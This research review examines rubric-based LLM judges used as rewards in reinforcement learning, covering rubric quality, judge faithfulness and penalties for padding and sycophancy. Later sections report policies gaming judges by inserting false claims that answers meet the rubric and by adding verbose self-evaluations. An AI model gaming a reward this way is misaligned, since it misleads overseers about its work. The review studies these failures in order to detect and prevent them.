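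The researchers also used Rubric-ARM to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. The judge only compares pairs, so they had it compare each sampled answer with the one the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next word. They ran each comparison in both orders and gave the sampled answer a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1 for winning neither, one or both. The policy's average on instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1 supplied the reward.

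These results show that generated rubrics can be useful, but the generator's reward depends only on whether the judge reaches the labelled verdict. Training therefore does not test whether the criteria describe what a good answer needs. A developer can read the rubrics, but would have to read a great many to know what standard the policy is learning.

### When a poor rubric is worse than none

A generated rubric can also make the judge less accurate. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested this with two eight-billion-parameter judges, built on Tulu3 and Qwen3, on comparisons in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each comparison, the untrained base model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then selected 300 comparisons that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one poor rubric (rated 1 or 2).

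The Qwen3 and Tulu3 judges were clearly following the rubrics, including the poor ones. With no rubric, Qwen3 chose the better answer about 61% of the time. A good rubric raised this to 74.7%, while a poor one lowered it to 49.3%. Tulu3 rose from about 50% to 58.5% with a good rubric and fell to 39.6% with a poor one. Randomly chosen rubrics made little difference to either judge.

The exact size of the effect is less certain because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the better answer from the worse one. A rubric that favored the wrong answer was therefore more likely to be rated poor. The experiment shows that misleading rubrics occur and do harm, but not how often they would occur in ordinary training.

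Kawabata and Sugawara propose training the judge to reject misleading rubrics. They generate 16 rubrics for each comparison, measure how each one changes the judge's confidence in the correct answer, and use the most helpful and most misleading as training examples. They train the generator to write rubrics like the helpful ones. They use GRPO to train the judge to label each rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before giving its verdict, with separate rewards for the label, the verdict and the format. If the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and the judge gives a new verdict without a rubric.

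In a test on the 300 comparisons, the researchers increased the share of poor rubrics from 10% to 90%. An ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the accuracy of the judge trained to reject rubrics fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, the trained judge also held up better overall, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good. The researchers suggest that weaker models may reject useful rubrics.

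A judge that can ignore a bad rubric can also ignore a developer's correction, which makes this repair a problem for developers who value rubrics because they can edit them. When the judge ignores a correction, it applies a standard that nobody wrote down. Kawabata and Sugawara worked only with model-written rubrics, so their results don't show how often the judge would reject a sound human edit.

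*RubricBench* compares machine-written criteria with human ones. Each of its 1,147 cases has a prompt, two answers, a human preference and an expert rubric, usually with four to six criteria. The experts wrote the rubrics without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the preferred answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had each judge choose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the expert rubric.

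| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across the seven judges in the experiment, including two not shown here, expert rubrics beat self-written ones by 22 to 28 points. More computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it generated 32 rubrics per case instead of 4. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria from the expert rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own.

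Two failures show what the machine-written rubrics missed. In one, a user gives a sum of 120,000 and a period of 30 years and asks what the savings will be, but doesn't give an interest rate. The expert rubric requires the answer to point out the missing information and ask for it. The machine-written rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so it favours an answer that invents a rate of 3% over one that asks for the rate. In the other, a user wants code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The expert rubric requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic, while the machine-written rubric treats "all cases" as a requirement.

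Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared five automatic methods of writing rubrics. The best, CheckEval, recovered 53.8% of the experts' criteria. It starts from general criteria chosen by people, so a general list may be a useful starting point for more specific rubrics. For all five methods, more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing in the expert rubric. The researchers call these "hallucinated", although some may be reasonable requirements that the experts left out.

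The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose difficult cases, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The human preferences and expert rubrics may also reflect similar tastes. The test of the OpenRubrics method prompted general-purpose models, so it doesn't measure how well a trained generator such as Rubric-ARM's would do. Still, a gap of more than 20 points for every judge is strong evidence that a capable model can't yet replace expert criteria by writing its own.

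### Training the judge on each criterion

A judge can misapply even good criteria. With expert rubrics, accuracy in *RubricBench* levelled off at about 85%. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge marked one answer as failing this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

DeepSeek-GRM, Rubric-ARM and C2 do little to correct this kind of error because they all reward the judge for choosing the right answer overall. A judge that gets several criteria wrong can still receive the full reward for accuracy if the errors don't change its choice. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, by researchers at Huawei, instead trains the judge on its decision about each criterion. Its tasks all involve images, such as reading charts, counting objects and solving geometry problems.

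The method first divides criteria into verifiable and fuzzy ones. A verifiable criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or the position of an object. For these, the judge only copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge doesn't see the correct value, since it might copy that instead. A fuzzy criterion, such as whether an answer means the same as a reference text, requires an understanding of language. For these, the judge sees the reference and gives a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge doesn't see the image in either case, because it might work out the solution itself and credit the answer for something the answer never stated.

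The researchers count a criterion as verifiable only if the value a program checks comes from the answer itself. Otherwise, a rubric writer could turn "the man in the red hat is standing to the left of the bicycle" into a true-or-false value, and the program would only be confirming the judge's opinion.

The researchers create training targets by having several frontier models independently apply the rubric to the same answer, then taking the median credit for each criterion. If five models gave a criterion credits of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, the target would be 1. The median limits the effect of a single outlier, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. For verifiable criteria, the researchers also keep an extracted value from one of the models whose credit matches the median.

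Reinforcement learning then trains the judge with two rewards. The judge earns the format reward if its output is valid structured data with every required field. The content reward is the average over all criteria, so a judge that gets three out of four right earns 0.75. Neither reward covers the judge's free-form reasoning.

On 1,000 held-out examples, the untrained judge handled 71.7% of criteria correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target outputs raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. The share of examples with every criterion correct rose from 51.9% to 85.5% with fine-tuning and 87.3% with reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from having reliable targets for each criterion, and reinforcement learning added little. Because the targets come from frontier models, the figures measure agreement with those models, not with people.

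The researchers also tested the judge on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers. It wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of decisions about answers that never stated a final choice. This rate rose to 15.1% when the judge did all the checking without the program, and to 15.7% when the judge could see the correct values and the image. On ordinary answers, accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 95.3% in every version, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

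Even the full system wrongly gave credit in 18.0% of decisions about answers written to fool it. The rate was higher for verifiable criteria (21.4%) than for fuzzy ones (13.7%), because the program can only check the value the judge extracts. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data were verifiable. Criteria about flattery or padding have no value to extract, so the judge makes those decisions itself.

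## How much do the rubric and the judge's reasoning reveal about the verdict?

A program can't check whether an answer is padded or flattering, so the rubric and the judge's own text are the only evidence of why such an answer passed. Developers who call this transparent may mean that people can read the standard, that they can trace the score to individual criteria, or that the judge's written reasoning states what actually produced the verdict. The design largely provides the first two, but whether the reasoning states the real cause of the verdict has to be tested.

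### Reading the standard and tracing the score

Under explicit aggregation, anyone with the rubric and the judge's verdict on each criterion can recompute the total score. But even a readable rubric may not determine which answer should win.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with someone asking how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one way and stays within 12 words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these qualities. If A's two criteria weigh 0.35 each and B's weigh 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin. Without weights, the rubric supports neither answer, so a judge that names a winner must be relying on an unwritten preference.

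The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, 200 pairs of answers with conflicts of this kind, each in both orders. When the prompt didn't specify how to make the trade-off, the model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases. In 119 of those, the output didn't include the deciding factor. When the prompt allowed a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, the model picked no winners. The output format changed along with the rule, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, developers can apparently avoid many of these unexplained verdicts by writing down how to make the trade-off, for example with fixed weights.

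Weaker judges don't always follow a written rule for handling conflicts between criteria. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the correct result for every criterion and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted, and not to use majority voting. With reasoning switched off, the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both orders, it chose the one that had won more criteria, as the banned majority vote would. In a related test with reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.

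Even a verdict that follows the rule can rest on disputable scores. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers in which four human raters all agreed that each answer was better than the other in some respect. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol should never have named a winner, but it did in 16 of 45 valid attempts. Those verdicts all followed from the model's own criterion scores, which differed from the human ones, so an auditor who only redid the arithmetic would find no mistake.

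Tracing a score also assumes that the verdict on a criterion depends on that criterion alone. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the same call, even for the same answer. If so, deleting a criterion about tone could change the verdict on accuracy. Grading each criterion in its own call, as *Autorubric* does, avoids the problem.

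### Testing whether the verdict follows the criterion

Reading a judge's explanation is not enough to find the cause of its verdict, so researchers change one part of the judge's input and run it again. Reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict, and the stated reasons should change to match. Adding an irrelevant label to an answer should change nothing. If the label changes the verdict and the reasons don't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful.

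Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge reverses its verdict when the criteria are reversed. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA, and had a third model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as it should in only 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the LLaMA cases. Random verdicts would have produced a reversal about half the time, so the judge strongly tended to repeat its original verdict.

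Some of those repeated verdicts may have been right. If "recommends emergency care" becomes "advises against emergency care", an answer that doesn't mention emergency care fails both versions. A companion test avoids this problem by changing the answer instead of the criterion. The researchers had a model write one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs. Faulty answers could explain some of the unchanged verdicts, although the researchers checked the answers by hand. The larger limitation is that they tested one small judge from 2024.

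Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a similar lack of response in seven judges that assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The judges kept the same verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the style or the order of the clauses. But they changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that, according to human annotators, changed how far the claim overreached.

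The judges were 12 percentage points more likely to react to overreach when an edit widened a claim (for example, from one basin to all basins) than when it made the claim more forceful (from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves"). Many tests of judges check only that harmless edits leave the verdict unchanged, so a judge that never changed its verdict would pass all of them.

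Other evidence suggests that judges do rely on a rubric when it contains a definite answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a frontier model wrote a rubric for each exam, and small judges using it gave the same scores as the most expensive judges. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more, so the rubric shaped the verdicts. But nearly all of its influence came from the exam's official answer included in the rubric, and a criterion about flattery has no such answer.

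### The same rule in different words

A judge should give the same verdict when a criterion is reworded without changing its meaning. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* with 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations. They wrote each criterion as a positive requirement and as an equivalent negated sentence. They also wrote a conditional version ("if the client has not asked for advice, ...") and an equivalent one with an exception. They wrote every version in both Korean and English.

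Six low-cost judges from three providers applied these versions to 60 translated conversations and 144 short constructed cases. A judge's verdict changed between two versions with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. When that happens, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whichever reading of the conversation is correct. Random variation explains some of the changes, but five of the six judges were quite consistent when they received the same request three times.

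In one case, a counsellor ended a conversation with a summary, as the rule required. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "met" for the positive version of the rule in English and Korean, and for the negated version in English. The negated Korean version required that the counsellor not finish the final turn without summarising. For that version, the judge wrote that the counsellor had summarised, but returned "violated". The explanation matches the conversation, so the mistake is visible only when someone compares the explanation with the rule and the verdict.

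The rate of changed verdicts depended heavily on the judge. On the constructed cases with Korean rubrics, it ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Han and Kim also ran Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning as a reference. Its rate was at most 3.5% in the comparisons they report for it, though 9.5% of its verdicts were missing. Claude had written all the test materials, which may have helped the Claude judges.

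People often write criteria that penalise faults as negations ("does not repeat itself") or with exceptions ("unless the user asks for detail"). In these results, the odds that two judges would disagree were 5.6 times as high for negated, conditional and exception versions as for positive ones. Describing the fault directly ("The answer is padded") and giving it a negative weight avoids the negation. But the judge then has to return "true" for something bad, which Mahmoud and colleagues warn against in their template as a source of confusion.

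Changes outside the criteria can also move verdicts:

- **Rewording the request:** *JudgeSense* (2026) compared the effect of rewording with each judge's own variation when the request stayed the same. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. The loss was 0.181 on the task that used graded levels and at most 0.057 on the others.
- **Rewriting the judge's instructions:** In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led to different preferred answers in 5 of 20 cases. The cases came from just ten questions and two judges, with 20 trials for each prompt.
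- **Renumbering the grades:** *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels and left the definitions alone. After conversion back to the original scale, agreement fell or at best held steady in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

To reproduce a verdict, an auditor needs the judge's complete prompt and the numbering of any grades, as well as the rubric and the judge model.

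### Influences that the reasons leave out

The most direct way to test a judge's written reasoning is to plant an irrelevant cue and check whether the explanation mentions it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They attached a made-up label to each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels within each pair and had the judges choose again. The table shows some of their results. The shift is the percentage-point difference in how often the judge chose the first text before and after the swap.

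| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual | 3 | 46% |

A judge's explanation can omit a factor that affected its verdict and mention one that had little effect. Claude-3-Haiku strongly favoured stories with the recent date but never gave the date as a reason. Qwen3-235B mentioned the ethnicity label in nearly half of its explanations, although the label hardly affected its choices.

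On average, the judges mentioned the labels in 10% of explanations for factual answers and 2% for stories. These averages slightly overstate the problem because they include labels such as gender, which barely affected the verdicts, so there was little to disclose. The judges are also old models, and their instructions named only correctness and clarity as standards.

It also matters whether the judge gives its reasons before or after its verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt listed the choice before the reason, so the judges probably explained decisions they had already written down. Rubric judges often explain first. Han and Kim found that judges agreed more when they wrote a rationale before the verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, rose from 0.71 to 0.78 with English rubrics and from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean ones. Writing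 the reasons first evidently affects the verdict, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons are complete.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, examined padding. A language model wrote two summaries with the same content, and the researchers then lengthened one with redundant text. Five open-weight judges with seven to nine billion parameters compared the two under three prompts. With one prompt, the judge had to give a verdict and a brief explanation. With another, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. With the third, it had to write notes on each criterion, supported by quotations, and then base its scores and verdict on those notes alone.

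| Prompt | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Four named criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Notes fixed before scoring | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

Naming the criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, even though conciseness was one of the criteria. The judges seem to have used the criteria to justify a preference they already had, since redundant text can pass for "completeness". Fixing the notes first worked much better. It also led the judges to call more ties, which was correct for these pairs, so the test doesn't show how well they would separate answers that differ in quality.

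The finding about named criteria may not apply to judges that record a verdict on each criterion. Tapwal and colleagues say their criterion-guided judge scores every criterion before deciding, but in their published prompt they ask it only for an overall verdict followed by an explanation. They also report no confidence intervals.

### Why training doesn't guarantee honest reasons

Training gives a judge little direct incentive to explain itself faithfully. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, for example, does not grade the judge's free-form reasoning. Suppose two judgements give an answer full credit for explaining a diagram, but one cites the relevant sentence and the other cites a sentence that isn't in the answer. Both earn the same reward if the credit is correct.

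Training doesn't necessarily make the reasons false, and it will indirectly favour careful reasoning if that leads to correct credits more often. But it favours reasoning for being useful, and a useful explanation can still leave out something that swayed the verdict.

The values the judge extracts for verifiable criteria are more dependable evidence. If the judge records a departure time of 14:30 and the answer gives 15:30, a developer can see the error without trusting the judge's reasoning.

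Developers can also let a judge depart from the rubric. Moonshot AI's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) describes a critic that may weigh the rubric against its own learned preferences. When a verdict conflicts with the rubric, a developer can't tell whether the judge made a mistake or departed from the rubric as permitted. The judges in C2 could also discard a rubric as misleading, but they at least left a record by labelling the rubric before giving the verdict.

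### What auditors can learn from the explanations

An explanation can help an auditor even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the judge reached its verdict, because it contains statements the auditor can check, which a scalar reward model's score does not. For example, if the judge's stated reason for failing an answer is that it "never mentions blotting the stain", the auditor can search the answer for "blot". A false statement reveals an error, whatever caused the verdict.

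Rao and Callison-Burch designed *Autorubric* to require an explanation for every verdict. When several judges grade the same answer, the framework keeps each judge's reasons so that reviewers can look into disagreements. But they warn that the explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and can't replace human review.

Separate verdicts on each criterion are useful even without the explanations. On Rao and Callison-Burch's 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's overall scores ranked the answers much as the reference labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The judge matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On the four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time, and most misses were by one step.

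In the same breakdown, two judges grading AI research tools disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of verdicts about listing items or covering a topic in depth. A developer could use those figures to decide which criteria to rewrite or send to human reviewers. A judge's explanations also let researchers sort its errors into types.

This kind of audit works best for errors that leave a false statement in the record, and is much weaker at detecting a hidden preference, such as one for longer answers. Suppose a judge passes a long answer for "explains the risks" and supports the verdict with an accurate quotation. An auditor could not tell from that record whether the judge would have failed a shorter answer containing the same sentence. To find out, the auditor has to remove the padding, rerun the judge and see whether the verdict changes.

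## Can verbosity and sycophancy be penalised by naming them in the rubric?

Once developers know that length sways a judge's verdicts, they can add a criterion that penalises padding, and they can do the same for flattery. This is the simplest version of the claim that a rubric makes a judge harder to exploit. It depends on five conditions:

1. Someone knows about the fault.
2. Someone can describe it in words that a judge can apply.
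3. The judge detects the fault when it occurs.
4. The penalty costs the policy more than the fault earns.
5. The policy doesn't find a close substitute that the criterion misses.

If any one of them fails, the policy can keep much of its undeserved reward.

### Finding the fault and describing it

Researchers sometimes plant a bias in a judge, so they know what to look for, but developers training a real policy have to discover the judge's weaknesses themselves, and the best-known weaknesses aren't always the strongest. In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing Markdown, GPT-4o scored 0.10 and the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.76.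 For every judge except Llama, this preference was stronger than any preference about length.

People showed a weaker preference for Markdown. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, since the two annotators agreed on only about half the pairs. Even so, a developer who wrote criteria only for padding and flattery would probably leave a larger bias untouched.

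Padding is hard to define. *CARE* (2026), a method for revising rubrics, instructs the model that writes the criteria to phrase them as objective yes-or-no questions and to avoid vague words such as "unnecessary", "appropriate" and "sufficient". Most definitions of padding need one of those words. "Repeats a point it has already made" avoids them, but it doesn't cover accurate detail that nobody asked for. "Exceeds 200 words" is objective, but it would fail a good answer to a question that needs 400.

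A clear criterion must also carry enough weight to cancel the points a fault earns, allowing for the cases the judge misses. Ordinary rubrics leave little weight for such penalties. According to Shan and Shao, 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied belonged to presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy these criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the rubric rewards "explicit coverage more directly than it penalizes verbosity".

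### Asking the judge to be more careful

A developer might hope to avoid writing a padding criterion at all by making the judge work more carefully. Soumik compared a plain request for a verdict with eight other strategies, four of which feature in the main results:

- **Both orders:** The judge compares the answers twice, with their positions swapped, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ.
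- **General rubric:** The judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, and also gives a verdict.
- **Step-by-step analysis:** The judge must analyse the answers before giving its verdict.
- **Combined:** The judge gets the rubric and the request for analysis in a single prompt, and makes the comparison in both orders.

To measure how much judges prefer padding, Soumik had a language model expand 50 short answers to almost three times their length on average, without adding new facts. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The table also shows how often each judge agreed with human preferences on 400 ordinary comparisons from the MT-Bench collection.

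| Judge | Padding score: plain prompt | Padding score: step-by-step | Padding score: combined | Human agreement: plain prompt | Human agreement: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
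| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a score can be as large as 0.14, so the plain-prompt scores for GPT-4o and Claude may not differ from zero.

The more elaborate prompts mostly made the preference for padding worse. Step-by-step analysis raised four judges' scores and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged, while the combined strategy raised every judge's score except Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some of these changes are small. Three reversed verdicts would take Gemini 2.5 Flash from +0.24 to +0.36, whereas GPT-4o's rise under the combined strategy would require at least eight. Soumik suggests that the longer prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. That would fit Tapwal and colleagues' experiment, in which judges became more susceptible to padding when their prompt named four general criteria, including conciseness.

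Agreement with people improved in several cases. But Soumik made 20 comparisons (four strategies for each of five judges), so about one would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no strategy worked. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by setting a strict threshold for the smallest p-value (0.05/20), a slightly looser one for the next (0.05/19), and so on. Soumik's paper gives three gains as still significant after correction in some places and two in others, and each count matches one of its two statistical tests. The combined strategy's gains for Claude (11.5 percentage points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.5 points) remain significant under both tests. Claude's 7.3-point gain from step-by-step analysis remains significant only under the regression, where its p-value of 0.0009 is below the threshold of about 0.0028. Its p-value in the simpler McNemar test is 0.004.

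These gains don't show that any judge became less susceptible to padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy agreed with people more often than any other configuration in the main results, but also favoured padded answers more than it had before. A developer who chose a judge's prompt by its overall agreement with people could therefore end up training a more long-winded policy.

A policy in training also gives the judge harder cases than MT-Bench does, because training favours whatever surface qualities the judge overrates. LLMBar is closer to that situation because it collects comparisons in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features. On 200 of its cases, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, but the combined strategy lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Judging in both orders caused part of that fall by turning some correct verdicts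 into ties.

As Soumik describes them, none of the nine strategies includes an instruction to treat padding as a fault. The results are therefore evidence against relying on general instructions to be careful, but they don't show whether a specific instruction would work better. The judges were also limited to models available in the first half of 2025.

### Telling the judge what not to credit

The best evidence for a specific instruction concerns a different trick, in which the policy's answers falsely state that they meet the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions. Before reinforcement learning, they prepared the policy in two ways, both of which used a larger "teacher" model that was given the rubric without showing it to the policy.

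One policy learned by imitating complete answers the teacher had written. The other learned by on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own answers and training moved its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Both policies then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge, Qwen3-32B, which marked each criterion true or false without explanation. The criteria all had positive weights, so none penalised a false claim.

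After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers searched the answers for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the answer's correctness, structure or length. They found such phrases in 75.2% of answers from the policy that had imitated the teacher and 1.7% of those from the other policy. When a prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the first policy's answer stated that it had presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. The second policy's answer contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

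Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers under new instructions. The judge was told not to give credit just because an answer claimed to be correct or compliant, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Policy | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
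|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated the teacher's answers, then reinforcement learning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The first policy's flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57 points each. Most of the drop came from the judge's own regrading, which lowered the overall score to 0.422. The check on quotations then lowered it to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognise an empty claim, but it hadn't done so under its original instructions. Detection therefore depends on the developer's instructions as well as on the judge model, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a judge by editing text.

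The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of naming the fault, because it introduced a requirement to quote evidence at the same time, and that requirement may have produced much of the effect by itself. Tapwal and colleagues also found that judges resisted padding much better when they had to write notes with quotations before scoring.

The second policy's small loss is also weak evidence that a stricter judge would treat good answers fairly. Only flagged answers could lose points, and 1.7% of answers were flagged, so the average could not have fallen by more than about 0.017, however harsh the new instructions were. The small loss does confirm that this policy rarely made such claims. The regraded scores come from a language model, and answers whose empty claims used words that the search didn't cover kept their original scores.

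The main limitation is that Wang and colleagues only regraded finished answers and didn't retrain the policy with the new instructions in the reward. The policy had been trained against a judge that accepted its claims, so a stricter judge could easily mark its answers down. A policy trained under the stricter instructions would have had 600 steps to find something else that the judge accepts.

Under the original instructions, every answer received full marks in 41.2% of the groups of eight answers from the first policy. In those groups, the trick inflated the average and also hid the difference between good and bad answers.

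### Why flattery is harder to test

Neither of these experiments measured sycophancy. A comparable test for compliments would be easy to build. Researchers could add praise for the user to half of a set of finished answers, then have the judge grade all of them with and without a criterion against flattery. This would show whether the judge detects the praise and whether the penalty is large enough.

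But sycophancy also includes agreeing with people when they are wrong, which can be done without flattery. Suppose someone writes that they feel fine and have decided to stop taking their blood pressure tablets. One answer opens with "What a thoughtful question!", then explains why stopping suddenly could be dangerous. Another says that the plan sounds reasonable. A criterion against compliments penalises the first answer and passes the second, which does far more harm.

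To penalise the second answer, the judge has to identify the advice as wrong, so a criterion such as "The answer agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy" is partly a test of its medical knowledge. Unlike a general rule, a rubric written for this prompt could require a warning about stopping the tablets, which would catch the bad answer without mentioning sycophancy.

Sycophancy is also hard to detect when users ask for opinions. If someone shares a poem and calls it their best work, a warm response might be sincere praise or an attempt to please. To tell which, a judge would need to see whether the assessment changes when the user introduces the same poem with "I think this one failed". A judge that grades one conversation at a time can't make this comparison. Developers could generate such pairs and reward the policy for giving the same assessment in both, but changing the training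 process is more work than adding a line to the rubric.

A rubric rule against opening compliments would have missed most of the sycophantic behaviour that OpenAI later described in GPT-4o, such as urging users to act impulsively.

### Putting the rule into the reward

Tests on finished answers can show that a judge detects a fault, but only training can show whether the policy then stops producing it. He, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *AdvancedIF*. At Meta, they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow long, complicated instructions, such as a request for a party invitation with a fixed number of exclamation marks and a bulleted list after the first paragraph.

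In early runs, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge, so the researchers added two questions to every rubric. The first asks whether the response is free of "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second asks whether it is complete, with no cut-off in the last sentence.

The second question can catch extreme length without defining padding. Models can write only up to a fixed limit, and an answer that rambles until it reaches the limit usually stops mid-sentence, which a judge can check at a glance. The question doesn't catch an answer that is twice as long as it should be but still finishes. The first question is much vaguer. The instructions in *CARE* would rule out wording like "weird" and "very verbose".

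He et al. made the penalty as heavy as possible by giving the policy a reward of 1 if the judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise. If the reward had been the share of criteria met, failing one of ten would have lowered it by only 0.1, and self-praise that misled the judge into passing two other criteria would still have raised the total. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the policy can't make up for a detected fault by passing other criteria.

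The judge still has to detect self-praise for the rule to work. If self-praise raised an answer's chance of passing all the other criteria from 40% to 60%, it would still increase the expected reward as long as the judge overlooked it more than two-thirds of the time. The all-or-nothing reward worked better overall in this case, with an average benchmark score of 58.1 compared with 53.6 for a reward based on the share of criteria met. But the benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion, so it favours a policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

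The researchers say that the two questions "fully address this issue" in their experiments. To check, they trained a policy without the questions and found that it tended to produce self-assessments or overlong answers. They describe this comparison as qualitative. They illustrate it with one pair of answers and don't report how many answers were affected in each condition.

In that example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10 for a kindergarten class, with about half involving fruit or vegetables. The policy trained with the extra questions writes five jokes and stops. The policy trained without them adds a note to every joke explaining which requirements it meets, assures the teacher that everything is in order, announces a revision of the second joke, and repeats the whole set several times.

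The first answer is plainly more usable, so the rule seems to have worked. It didn't make the policy better at following the instructions, though. The teacher asked for about half the jokes to involve fruit or vegetables. All five do in the first answer, and four of the five do in the cluttered one. Removing self-praise takes away one way of misleading the judge about such mistakes, but the judge still has to notice them.

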